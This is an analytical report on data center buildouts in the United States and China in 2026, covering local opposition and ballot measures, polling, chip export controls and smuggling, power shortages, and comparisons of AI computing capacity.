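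Andrew Stokols of Singapore Management University, who studies China's inland data centers, told AFP that they don't necessarily create a "huge spillover effect" on local jobs. Officials hope other digital industries will follow the data centers, but Stokols said immediate benefits had been elusive in China and elsewhere. Figures from Ulanqab partly support this view. In the first half of 2026, its computing industry used 90% more electricity than a year earlier, but its revenue rose only 12%, according to Xinhua. Companies that run their own models there may record their income in Beijing or Hangzhou, which would leave Ulanqab with less to tax.

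A better test would compare counties that got data centers with similar ones that didn't, before and after construction. It would also have to follow the people who moved away, since a county's average income can rise simply because engineers replace farmers.

### Why there is so little visible opposition

Some residents have clearly gained, and many may be glad of the data centers. A road and steady customers mean more in a township that young people were leaving than they would in a rich suburb of Washington. But local gains alone can't explain why residents are quiet, because American data centers bring them too and many of their neighbors still fight them.

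Chinese residents also have less reason to object to data centers over electricity bills. The government sets household power prices and keeps them low partly by charging businesses more. A new data center can therefore raise the wholesale price of power without raising its neighbors' bills, at least until officials change the household rate. This removes one of the most common American complaints throughout China, not only in the country's west.

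Remoteness probably helps limit opposition too, but it is only part of the explanation. Sinocities counts Ulanqab, Horinger, Zhongwei, Qingyang and Gui'an as the more remote clusters. Gui'an is far from the coast, but its province, Guizhou, is more than twice as densely populated as Virginia. Huawei's data center in Gui'an gives off a constant low hum, the kind of noise that Virginians have complained about. Rural Americans have also stopped projects in thinly populated counties.

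The remaining explanations are fear and the lack of any local vote on whether to build. During the land disputes, the authorities punished people in Inner Mongolia for protesting and for talking to foreigners, but herders protested anyway and the news reached New York. A large protest against data centers in Ulanqab would therefore probably have left some trace, unless controls have become much tighter since 2016. Small disputes over compensation or wells could stay hidden much more easily.

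Few residents of Ulanqab probably have a strong reason to oppose the data centers, and those who do probably have little chance of stopping them and good reason to keep quiet. Wuhu, where companies are building on former rice fields in a crowded part of eastern China, would be a better place to study why residents don't object. If people there complain openly about lost land or noise, remoteness probably explains much of the quiet in the west. If they don't, the more likely explanations would be generous compensation or fear, and a reporter would need to find the families who used to farm the island to learn which.

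## The votes of November 2026 and what followed

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side against data centers won 40. Ohio had 21 of the measures, Illinois seven, Maine four and Kansas three. California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin had one each. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the measures by type for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections.

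| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans | 5 | All passed |
| Partial bans, including bans on large data centers only | 12 | All passed |
| Six-month moratoria | 3 | All passed |
| New zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | All passed |
| Proposals to allow a particular project or site | 6 | All failed |
| Advisory questions | 9 | All went against data centers |
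| Review of large industrial projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

The nine advisory votes, including all seven in Illinois, don't bind officials. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) therefore overstates the results by describing every one except Harwood's as a ban or a halt to all planned facilities.

Many of the partial bans depend on size. The Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). This limit allows most traditional data centers but blocks the big AI campuses. The first phase of Envision's campus in Ulanqab would use almost five times the limit. Trapnell also lists five outright bans in Ohio, while Ballotpedia counts three, probably because some of the five have narrow exceptions.

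### How large the majorities were

Most of the results were lopsided. In *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), Lundry reports that the side favoring restrictions won 73% of about 260,000 votes. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker Lundry built, lists 47 measures on 3 November, six more than Ballotpedia. Most of the difference seems to come from Maine, where Lundry counts seven moratoria and Ballotpedia three. McCauley's *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (2026) also gives Ballotpedia's total as 47, but for the whole year up to 13 November.

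| Place | What voters decided | Share against data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan County, Illinois | Advisory question | 88% |
| Perry, Ohio | Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 87% |
| Alhambra, California | Ban | 83%, with counting unfinished |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Four rezonings covering about 546 acres | About 80% |
| Ashville, Ohio | The village's terms with the developer EdgeConneX | About 80% |
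| Grove City, Ohio | Public votes on large developments | 55% |
| Sprigg Township, Ohio | Adoption of zoning | 53% |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Review of large industrial projects | 24% |

Of the common types of measure, advisory votes on whether people wanted data centers at all showed the strongest opposition, with an average of 81% voting against them. Restrictions averaged 79% support in votes on specific projects and 71% where the measure banned only data centers above a certain size. Rules about procedure averaged 51%. Lundry concludes that people reject a data center they can picture but are less sure about a process. Procedural rules also affect factories and housing, so some voters who dislike data centers might still oppose the rules. The averages also come from different towns, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

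Harwood's measure was one of these procedural rules. It would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large industrial project. Voters rejected it 325 to 105, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026). That headline is misleading, because the city had already rezoned 320 acres in 2025 for a data center by the developer Applied Digital, and the measure would not have affected that project. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, also objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers. Supporters blamed the defeat on a campaign against the measure, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026).

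These places were not a random sample of the country. Mahoney reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, and residents who are content with their data center have little reason to organize a vote. Only about 260,000 people voted on the measures, compared with more than 9.5 million in the Texas Senate race.

Data centers did win a local vote soon afterward. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in industrial bonds for a project by the company Serverfarm, according to *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (Platt, 2026). Under the ordinances, the city leases the project to the developer's companies, which make agreed payments in place of taxes. Residents had forced the referendum with two petitions, each with 425 signatures. But the vote was on the financing, and construction had already begun.

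Two more votes are due in December. On 8 December, Hollis, Maine, votes on a moratorium. On 15 December, Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a ban on large data centers, after more than 700 residents signed a petition. Stark Power has proposed a $3.4 billion project there, according to Bismarck Source's *Mandan Voters Decide on Proposed Data Center Ban* (2026).

### Data centers in the campaigns

Candidates for many offices also campaigned on the issue. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on these ads by more than three to one, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

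In Ohio's Senate race, Democrat Sherrod Brown's ads called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Brown won 50% to 45%, according to early results in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). In Texas, Democrat James Talarico beat Republican Ken Paxton 55% to 43% in the Senate race. Talarico had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

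The Texas governor's race mattered more for data centers, because the governor has more direct influence over state permits. Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising a moratorium that would last until lawmakers had set rules on property rights, air, water and electricity. The next legislative session runs until mid-2027, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

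By then Abbott had stopped defending unrestricted building. He had already paused grid connections when he told the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to halt data center permits. Texans therefore chose between two candidates who both wanted to slow construction. Hinojosa promised to stop new approvals, but that may not affect campuses already under construction. These include the 1.8 GW Stargate Frontier and Nexus Hubbard, which is designed for 6.4 GW and meant mostly for the AI company Anthropic.

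In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews unseated Senator Darline Graham with ads about "Data Center Darline", according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Georgia elected Keisha Lance Bottoms, who wants to pause data center construction, as governor. For the first time since 1996, Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates the state's utilities. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors, and its affiliates spent millions of dollars on races around the country, with little success.

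The clearest case of voters punishing data center supporters was in Piqua, a small Ohio city where Meta plans a data center of up to 1.4 GW. Residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Because the recall was over one project, it is much better evidence of how voters viewed that project than a Senate race fought over prices, corruption and a war.

### How much the issue moved votes

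Polls gave mixed evidence of how much AI and data centers mattered to voters. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said the issue was a major or crucial factor in their choice for Congress, compared with 90% for government corruption and 89% for the cost of living. In an NBC poll before the election, only 3% named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

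An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot shows how much the wording matters. In a survey of 1,952 registered voters dated 29 October and paid for by OpenAI, TrueDot randomly split the sample in half. It asked one half how much the candidates' views on data centers had affected their choice, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those views had affected their choice at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. The share answering "a lot" or "some" fell to 33%. OpenAI has an interest in a low number, but the random split makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss. NBC's 56% is therefore probably too high as a measure of influence.

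Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated were "boosters" on its scale of AI views. This would be good evidence that these views hurt them only if boosters were rarer among Republicans who won, and Republicans in Congress as a group lean toward supporting data centers. Reason points to contrary evidence that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats less to attack. Campaigns may also have run more of these ads in races that were already difficult.

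NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground races. The poll was conducted for Climate Power, an advocacy group, and a party can lead on an issue without gaining many votes from it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most opponents of a local data center voted Democratic. But most Republicans also opposed having one nearby, and they still voted predominantly Republican.

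Data centers could have decided some close races. To reverse the result in Ohio, about one voter in 40 would have had to switch from Brown to Husted. Data centers could plausibly have changed that many votes there, though no poll shows that they did. In Texas, about one in 16 would have had to switch from Talarico to Paxton, so data centers alone are unlikely to have decided that race.

### Nearby, in general, or for now

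National polls on a data center nearby agree fairly well, despite asking different groups of people.

| Poll in 2026 | Who answered | What it asked about | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, May | Americans | Building an AI data center in their community | Seven in 10 |
| University of Massachusetts, August | 1,000 adults | Building data centers in their community | 65% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Voters | A new data center in their community | 76% |
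| CBS exit poll, November | Voters | Building a data center in their community | 76% |

The two exit polls may not be independent, because American television networks have often shared one survey. They also cover only people who voted, in a year when Democrats did very well. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), a TPM article by the researchers who ran the University of Massachusetts survey, gives lower figures of 76%, 67% and 52% respectively. These polls suggest that the local ballot results, though not from a random sample, were not far from national opinion.

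People are much less hostile to data centers far from where they live. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. At least a quarter of these voters objected to a data center in their town but not to data centers in the country as a whole. Those views aren't necessarily inconsistent, because neighbors bear the noise and construction while people everywhere can use the AI.

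In October, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction, according to a Bowling Green State University poll that Trapnell cites without giving the wording or sample size. The 71% can't be read as the share who want no more data centers, because someone who would accept one under stricter rules can also support a pause while officials write them. But the poll may be a better guide to what a governor can do than the polls about people's own towns, because many of the winners had promised a moratorium.

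The reasons people give also depend on how pollsters ask. In TrueDot's survey, the most common reason was higher electricity bills (23%), ahead of harm from AI (15%), strain on the grid (15%) and water use (13%). When the University of Massachusetts researchers let people answer in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage and 15% their quality of life. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters said they expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bill. The evidence for such increases is so far stronger in PJM's region than in Texas, where the measured effect on wholesale prices has been small.

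### What the winners can do

Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor it reviewed support stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 support bans or moratoria. The incoming governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have all promised moratoria, according to *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026). Hannah Pingree, the next governor of Maine, has also called for a pause, after Janet Mills vetoed one in the spring. Goldman Sachs says that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. Much less than that may be lost, since a state can restrict data centers without stopping them.

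Few of these promises can take effect before the winners take office in 2027, and some will need legislation. In Texas, Democrats won the state House but not the Senate, so Hinojosa will need Republican votes to pass new laws. In Wisconsin, Governor-elect David Crowley first opposed a moratorium but came to support one under pressure from a Republican opponent. After the election, he was discussing rules that would require developers to disclose their water and energy use, show community support for a project, and protect other customers from its energy costs.

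Democrats also won both houses of Congress. Senator Edward Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". The new majority can investigate companies without the president's agreement, but a national moratorium would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Trump is perhaps still the industry's most powerful supporter, so the states will probably act first.

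Supporters of data centers have several ways around a local refusal, though none is easy:

- **Federal action.** The president can speed up federal permits or offer federal land, but can't simply cancel a town's zoning vote.
- **State law.** A legislature can often override local rules. In Ohio, Republicans kept the legislature but lost their supermajority in the House, so a bill to undo the new local bans would probably need the signature of Governor-elect Amy Acton, who has promised a moratorium.
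- **The courts.** Developers can sue, as two companies have done in Loudoun County, Virginia.
- **Public institutions.** In Michigan, residents of Ypsilanti Township are fighting a data center planned by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The state's public universities are largely exempt from local zoning.

The industry's public response was more conciliatory. On 5 November, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds". Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said developers had to keep building trust and warned that places with moratoria could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

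In March, the companies made a White House pledge to shield other customers from higher power prices, the most common worry in TrueDot's survey. PJM's market monitor says they can't keep that pledge under the current auction rules. Protecting customers from higher prices may not end the opposition anyway. In the same survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited data centers. Even a developer that pays for a substation can anger residents by hiding its name until the county is ready to vote.

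### "US data, computing in China"

After the American vote, people on the Chinese internet joked that if Americans won't have data centers, their companies can build them in China. On 9 November, Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, took up the joke in an editorial carried by People's Daily Online, *'US data, computing in China' is more than just a tongue-in-cheek phrase* (2026). It argues that China has the equipment, power and engineers that American companies need, but it calls the idea "far from reality" and blames American technology restrictions for this.

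The editorial puts construction costs at $8 million to $12 million per megawatt in the United States and $5.5 million to $6.5 million in China. These figures must leave out the chips, since Epoch AI estimates $38 million per megawatt for a fully equipped site. If the chips cost the same in both countries, building in China would save about 4% to 17% of the total. The editorial also says American projects generally take more than three years, compared with about 12 months for 100 MW in China. Caixin Global gives 12 to 24 months for American construction, so the longer figure probably includes waiting for permits and a grid connection.

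US law would block the most valuable version of the idea. An American company needs a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China, even for its own use. Buying Chinese chips would not avoid the problem, because the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips without authorization could also violate export rules. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts Chinese companies' access to large collections of Americans' health, financial, location and other sensitive data. Under the rule, many cloud contracts can go ahead only with strict security measures.

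An American company could still process less sensitive data in China on ordinary servers, but that would do little to replace a canceled AI campus. The large American companies that use data centers in China mostly use them to serve customers there. Apple stores Chinese users' cloud data in the country, and Microsoft offers a cloud service there, separate from its global cloud, through a subsidiary of VNET, the company behind the Ulanqab campus.

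## Where the two countries stand at the end of 2026

The American lead over China in data centers is between about 1.3 to 1 and 12 to 1, depending on the measure. For AI computing, the best estimate is about 7 to 1. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% went to China, counting the chips China makes itself.

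| Measure | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center sites, August 2026 | 5,427 | 449 | 12 to 1 | Cloudscene |
| Share of world capacity, data centers of all kinds | 39% | 22% | 1.8 to 1 | S&P Global |
| Share of AI computing added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Forecast electricity use in 2030, in terawatt-hours (billion kWh) | About 425 | 329 | 1.3 to 1 | IEA for the US, BNEF for China |
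| Spending on AI infrastructure | Top hyperscalers | Four largest firms | 8 to 1 | Goldman Sachs |

The gap between the two countries is widest in the number of sites, but this is the least informative measure. Fox News' *US adversary turns up the heat on America’s AI lead* (2026) reports that Stanford University, which uses Cloudscene's figures in its AI Index, cautions that they don't account for a site's size, computing capacity or how busy it is. Directories also disagree on the American total. Newsweek's *China’s AI Data Center Boom* (2026) cites the Danish database Data Center Map, which lists just over 3,000 American sites and another 1,400 in development. Cloudscene's count for China could be off by as much or more.

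Capacity is a better measure, but only for data centers that already exist. BNEF expects China's live IT capacity to more than double in five years, and the north and northwest could have a third of it by 2030. There is no reliable comparable figure for the United States, and no reliable list of Chinese plans. The Federal Reserve (2026) left China out of its chart of AI clusters planned up to 2030 because it had too little information, and it treated its figures for existing Chinese systems as lower bounds. Announced plans are also unreliable in both countries, as AEP Ohio's shrunken queue and Ulanqab's unbuilt projects show.

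### AI computing, electricity and money

Epoch AI's researchers could trace AI chips through customs records because companies package nearly all the advanced ones in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

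Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That was about 3% of the world's AI computing and a third of China's, which implies rough totals of 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide and 2 million in China. The United States would have had about 16 million.

The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, China would have had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, and the American lead would have been between 5 to 1 and 6 to 1.

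These totals count chips by location, which isn't always where their users or owners are. Chinese companies rent computing abroad, and American companies own a great deal of computing outside the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The two countries are much closer in electricity use. BNEF forecasts that China's data centers will use 329 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2030, up 151%, according to The Star. In 2025 the IEA forecast that American data centers would use about 425 TWh in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024. The comparison is rough because the forecasts come from different organizations. Electricity use is also a poor measure of AI computing, since both totals include ordinary cloud services and Chinese AI chips use more electricity for the same work.

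The ratio of American to Chinese spending is almost the same as the ratio for AI computing, as expected when chips and servers make up most of the cost. Goldman Sachs estimated that the top American hyperscalers outspent the four largest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one, and Ma reached a similar figure. Ma suggests that Chinese technology companies have spent less partly because they rely on state-backed data centers as much as on their own. If so, the ratio exaggerates the gap between the two countries' total spending.

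### Why China is short of chips

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it eased the rules for Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory, and for a comparable AMD chip. Officials now review each export application separately. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the change could allow exports of up to a million chips.

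Far fewer Nvidia H200 chips have reached China than American licenses allow. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more Chinese buyers had American licenses by July, but deliveries were still negligible. China's government also limited imports because it wants Chinese companies to rely on Chinese chips. In August it approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, under import licenses that it grants case by case. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 H200s under its American license, but Beijing required most of them to stay outside mainland China.

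Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The company left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

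About 600,000 more H200s may be in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hasn't approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). The $2.4 billion in licensed sales can't account for all of them, since that would be only $4,000 a chip, about a tenth of the price of Nvidia's newer B300. If the figure is right and Beijing let them all in, China's AI computing capacity would rise about 30% from its level at the end of 2025.

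**Renting chips abroad.** A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could often rent one in Southeast Asia. On 15 November, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule to close this route (BIS, 2026). The interim final rule, which applies while the government considers public comments, took effect on 19 November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026).

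A US rule now requires companies to get a license to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore or Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the rule also restricts exports to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule will bring much closer scrutiny of chip sales to third-party data centers abroad.

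The rule seems to have had a quick effect. According to *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), Nvidia has reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and some data center operators there with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. The article also points out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad, which leaves a large gap.

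**Smuggling.** Trade records offer some evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and exporters record where they send them. Nanos and colleagues argue that the prices are stronger evidence. Servers entering China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers.

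They estimate that over 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the efficiency of Google's Omaha campus or Nvidia's GB200 racks, that is 1.3 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents, near or above the top of Epoch AI's range for the end of 2025.

### What China can make itself

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia should ship 5.9 million chips with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, or 6% using the estimates most favorable to Huawei. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, so these figures leave out part of the country's output.

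The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and about 510,000 will use HBM that the company stockpiled or smuggled from abroad. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

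Huawei's processors are also weaker because its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. China probably won't have its own version of those machines until after 2030. SMIC's best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the process that Nvidia's Taiwanese supplier, TSMC, uses for its newest chips.

Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting more chips into one system, and its chips compare better on price. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000 and an Nvidia B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much computing per dollar but moves about the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Memory speed often limits how fast a model writes an answer, so Huawei's chips may be reasonable value for inference. They are less attractive for training, partly because Epoch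 AI found that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is more pessimistic still about Huawei, arguing that the company wouldn't reach half of Nvidia's output by 2027 even if it increased production a hundredfold. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, which imply that a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times Nvidia's. But both expect Huawei to remain far behind for years.

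### Why the United States is short of power

American companies can buy the best chips but may wait years for the power to run them. If 78% of Nvidia's 2026 output goes to the United States, the country will receive the equivalent of about 18 million H100s. At the efficiency of GB200 racks, those chips would need about 14 GW of IT capacity, or somewhat less if many are Nvidia's newer Rubin chips.

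Builders can finish an American data center in one to two years, but the power supply often takes longer:

- **Grid connection.** The utility has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and speculative requests slow the work down.
- **Equipment.** By 2025, buyers were waiting two to four years for large transformers, and the main makers of gas turbines had sold most of their production for several years ahead.
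- **Power plants.** New gas plants wait so long for connection agreements in PJM's region that high capacity prices have brought in little new supply.

Data centers put much less strain on the power system in China than in the United States. BNEF forecasts that China's data centers will use 329 TWh in 2030, or 2.4% of the country's expected electricity use. The IEA's forecast for American data centers equals about a tenth of the electricity the United States uses now. Vice President JD Vance told Fox Business that the broader problem was America's ability to build enough power, according to Fox News. China Money Network, summarizing CNN's report from Ulanqab, contrasts China's surplus of green energy with the aging American grid.

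Rich companies can get around part of this problem. Electricity is a small part of an AI data center's cost, so these companies can pay far more than other customers for turbines, batteries or an existing power plant. But if turbine factories are already at full capacity, paying more mainly gets one buyer's order filled before another's.

Getting permission to build is becoming a separate obstacle for American data centers, and it makes the power shortage worse because residents can fight substations, transmission lines and gas plants as well as the data centers themselves. Governors have also begun to pause approvals.

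### The argument that resistance helps China

President Trump wrote in early September that "China could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement". Gordon Chang, a commentator on China, told Fox News that Beijing would struggle to erase the American lead if the United States kept building at the same pace, and that opposition could slow construction. Vance said there was "a very good chance" of losing the AI race if Democrats regained control of Congress, which they did in November.

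American resistance will give China the lead only if four things are true: a lack of sites limits American growth more than a lack of chips or power does, developers fail to build their stopped projects elsewhere, China can fill its data centers with good chips, and extra computing produces better models.

### Are sites the limit?

So far, the national figures show no sign that local resistance is slowing the American buildout. The American share of new AI computing rose in the first half of 2026, when Data Center Watch counted up to $198 billion in blocked or delayed projects. If Nvidia can sell every advanced chip it makes, the chips meant for a canceled data center will go into another building or to another company. IFP's researchers were worried about the same scarcity of chips when they asked whether making H200s for China would leave fewer for American customers.

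The best objection is that these figures lag behind local opposition. Most of the data centers that opened in early 2026 got their permits before the opposition spread nationwide. A project that lost its permit this year might have opened in 2027 or 2028, so any shortage of sites should appear then.

Sites and power are also hard to separate, because developers need land where the utility can soon deliver hundreds of megawatts. When a county rejects such a site, the developer may also lose its place in the grid queue. Local opposition could therefore hurt developers even if power is the underlying shortage. In 2026 chips and power still seem to be tighter limits than sites, but that could change by 2028 if the new governors keep their promises.

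### Where stopped projects go

The evidence on relocation consists of a handful of cases, such as Tract's in Arizona, and the judgment of people who study the industry. It suggests that many projects move or shrink, but it isn't enough to estimate what share do.

Companies can also build abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 GW of very large projects outside the United States, China and Europe, though it warns that these have a higher risk of failing. An American company that builds in the Persian Gulf or Australia keeps the computing power, but the United States loses the tax revenue and some control over the site.

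If more states adopt moratoria, past relocations may be a poor guide to 2027, because in those cases a developer could simply move to the next county.

In the worst case, all the projects Heatmap counted as canceled this year, about 7 GW at Epoch AI's standard cost, would have opened in 2026 with GB200 chips, and none of them relocated. The United States would then end the year with about 25 million H100-equivalents instead of 34 million, not counting the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

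China would have about 4 million. That includes Huawei's output for 2026, the entire Hong Kong stockpile, and another half million from smugglers and smaller Chinese chipmakers. The American lead would fall from more than 8 to 1 to about 6 to 1, or to about 5 to 1 with SemiAnalysis's higher estimate of smuggling.

The real loss is much smaller, since many of those projects were due to open later and some would have failed anyway. Opposition would have to stop far more construction for several years to erase a lead of this size.

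### Can China fill its buildings?

China's main constraint is chips, rather than land or power. Huawei's entire chip output for 2026 would fill about 1.6 GW of data centers, at the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI estimates for VNET's Ulanqab campus. Companies have signed agreements for about 17.5 GW in Ulanqab alone, which would take all of Huawei's output for about 11 years at the 2026 rate. Many data centers in western China were short of customers in 2025, and a shortage of good chips could leave new ones partly empty.

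China's construction speed is therefore less of an advantage than it appears, and it isn't always exceptional. Huawei's buildings near Hohhot have taken an average of about two years to go from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, according to Epoch AI.

A policy change could ease China's chip shortage much faster than Huawei can. A million H200s, the most that IFP thought the January rule might permit, would add more computing power than Huawei will produce all year. CFR estimates that three million in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those sales depend on officials in Washington and Beijing, whose decisions could change the balance between the two countries more than the county votes that Trump complains about.

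Chinese chips are also becoming more useful. They already run popular AI models and are beginning to train some, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Developers in China will probably still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, but they can train on slower ones at a higher cost, so China will likely keep producing strong models. But China still doesn't have enough chips to match the American build-out, and Europe 2031 assumes that its share of AI computing, measured by power, will rise only from 11% to about 15% by 2031.

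### Does more computing make better models?

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in computing power alone would suggest. The best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, while the leading American ones are closed and run only on servers their developers choose. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models take to match closed models' scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

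Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, all at 53. Stanford found in March that the leading American model was only 2.7% ahead of the leading Chinese one on the measure it examined, according to Linn Valley.

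Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, was surprised that the gap hadn't grown despite the difference in computing power, and discusses why in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026). Lambert considers open-model developers highly skilled, especially at keeping up on well-known benchmarks, but finds closed models more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. The real gap may therefore be wider than three months. Lambert also thinks the long-term contest depends more on economics than ability, because developers need revenue to pay for the next round of computing.

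Computing may still matter even though the gap is small, because following takes less of it than leading. A developer that is behind can copy published methods and train on the answers of a stronger model, while moving ahead takes original experiments that use a great deal of computing. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers could close much of the remaining gap, but they would then have less to copy and would need more computing of their own to take the lead.

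Computing power has a more direct effect on how many people can use a model, because each answer takes chip time. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices and weaker demand probably explain part of that gap, but a company short of chips also has less capacity to sell. If American companies ran short of data centers, they would probably have to raise prices or limit use well before Chinese models overtook theirs.
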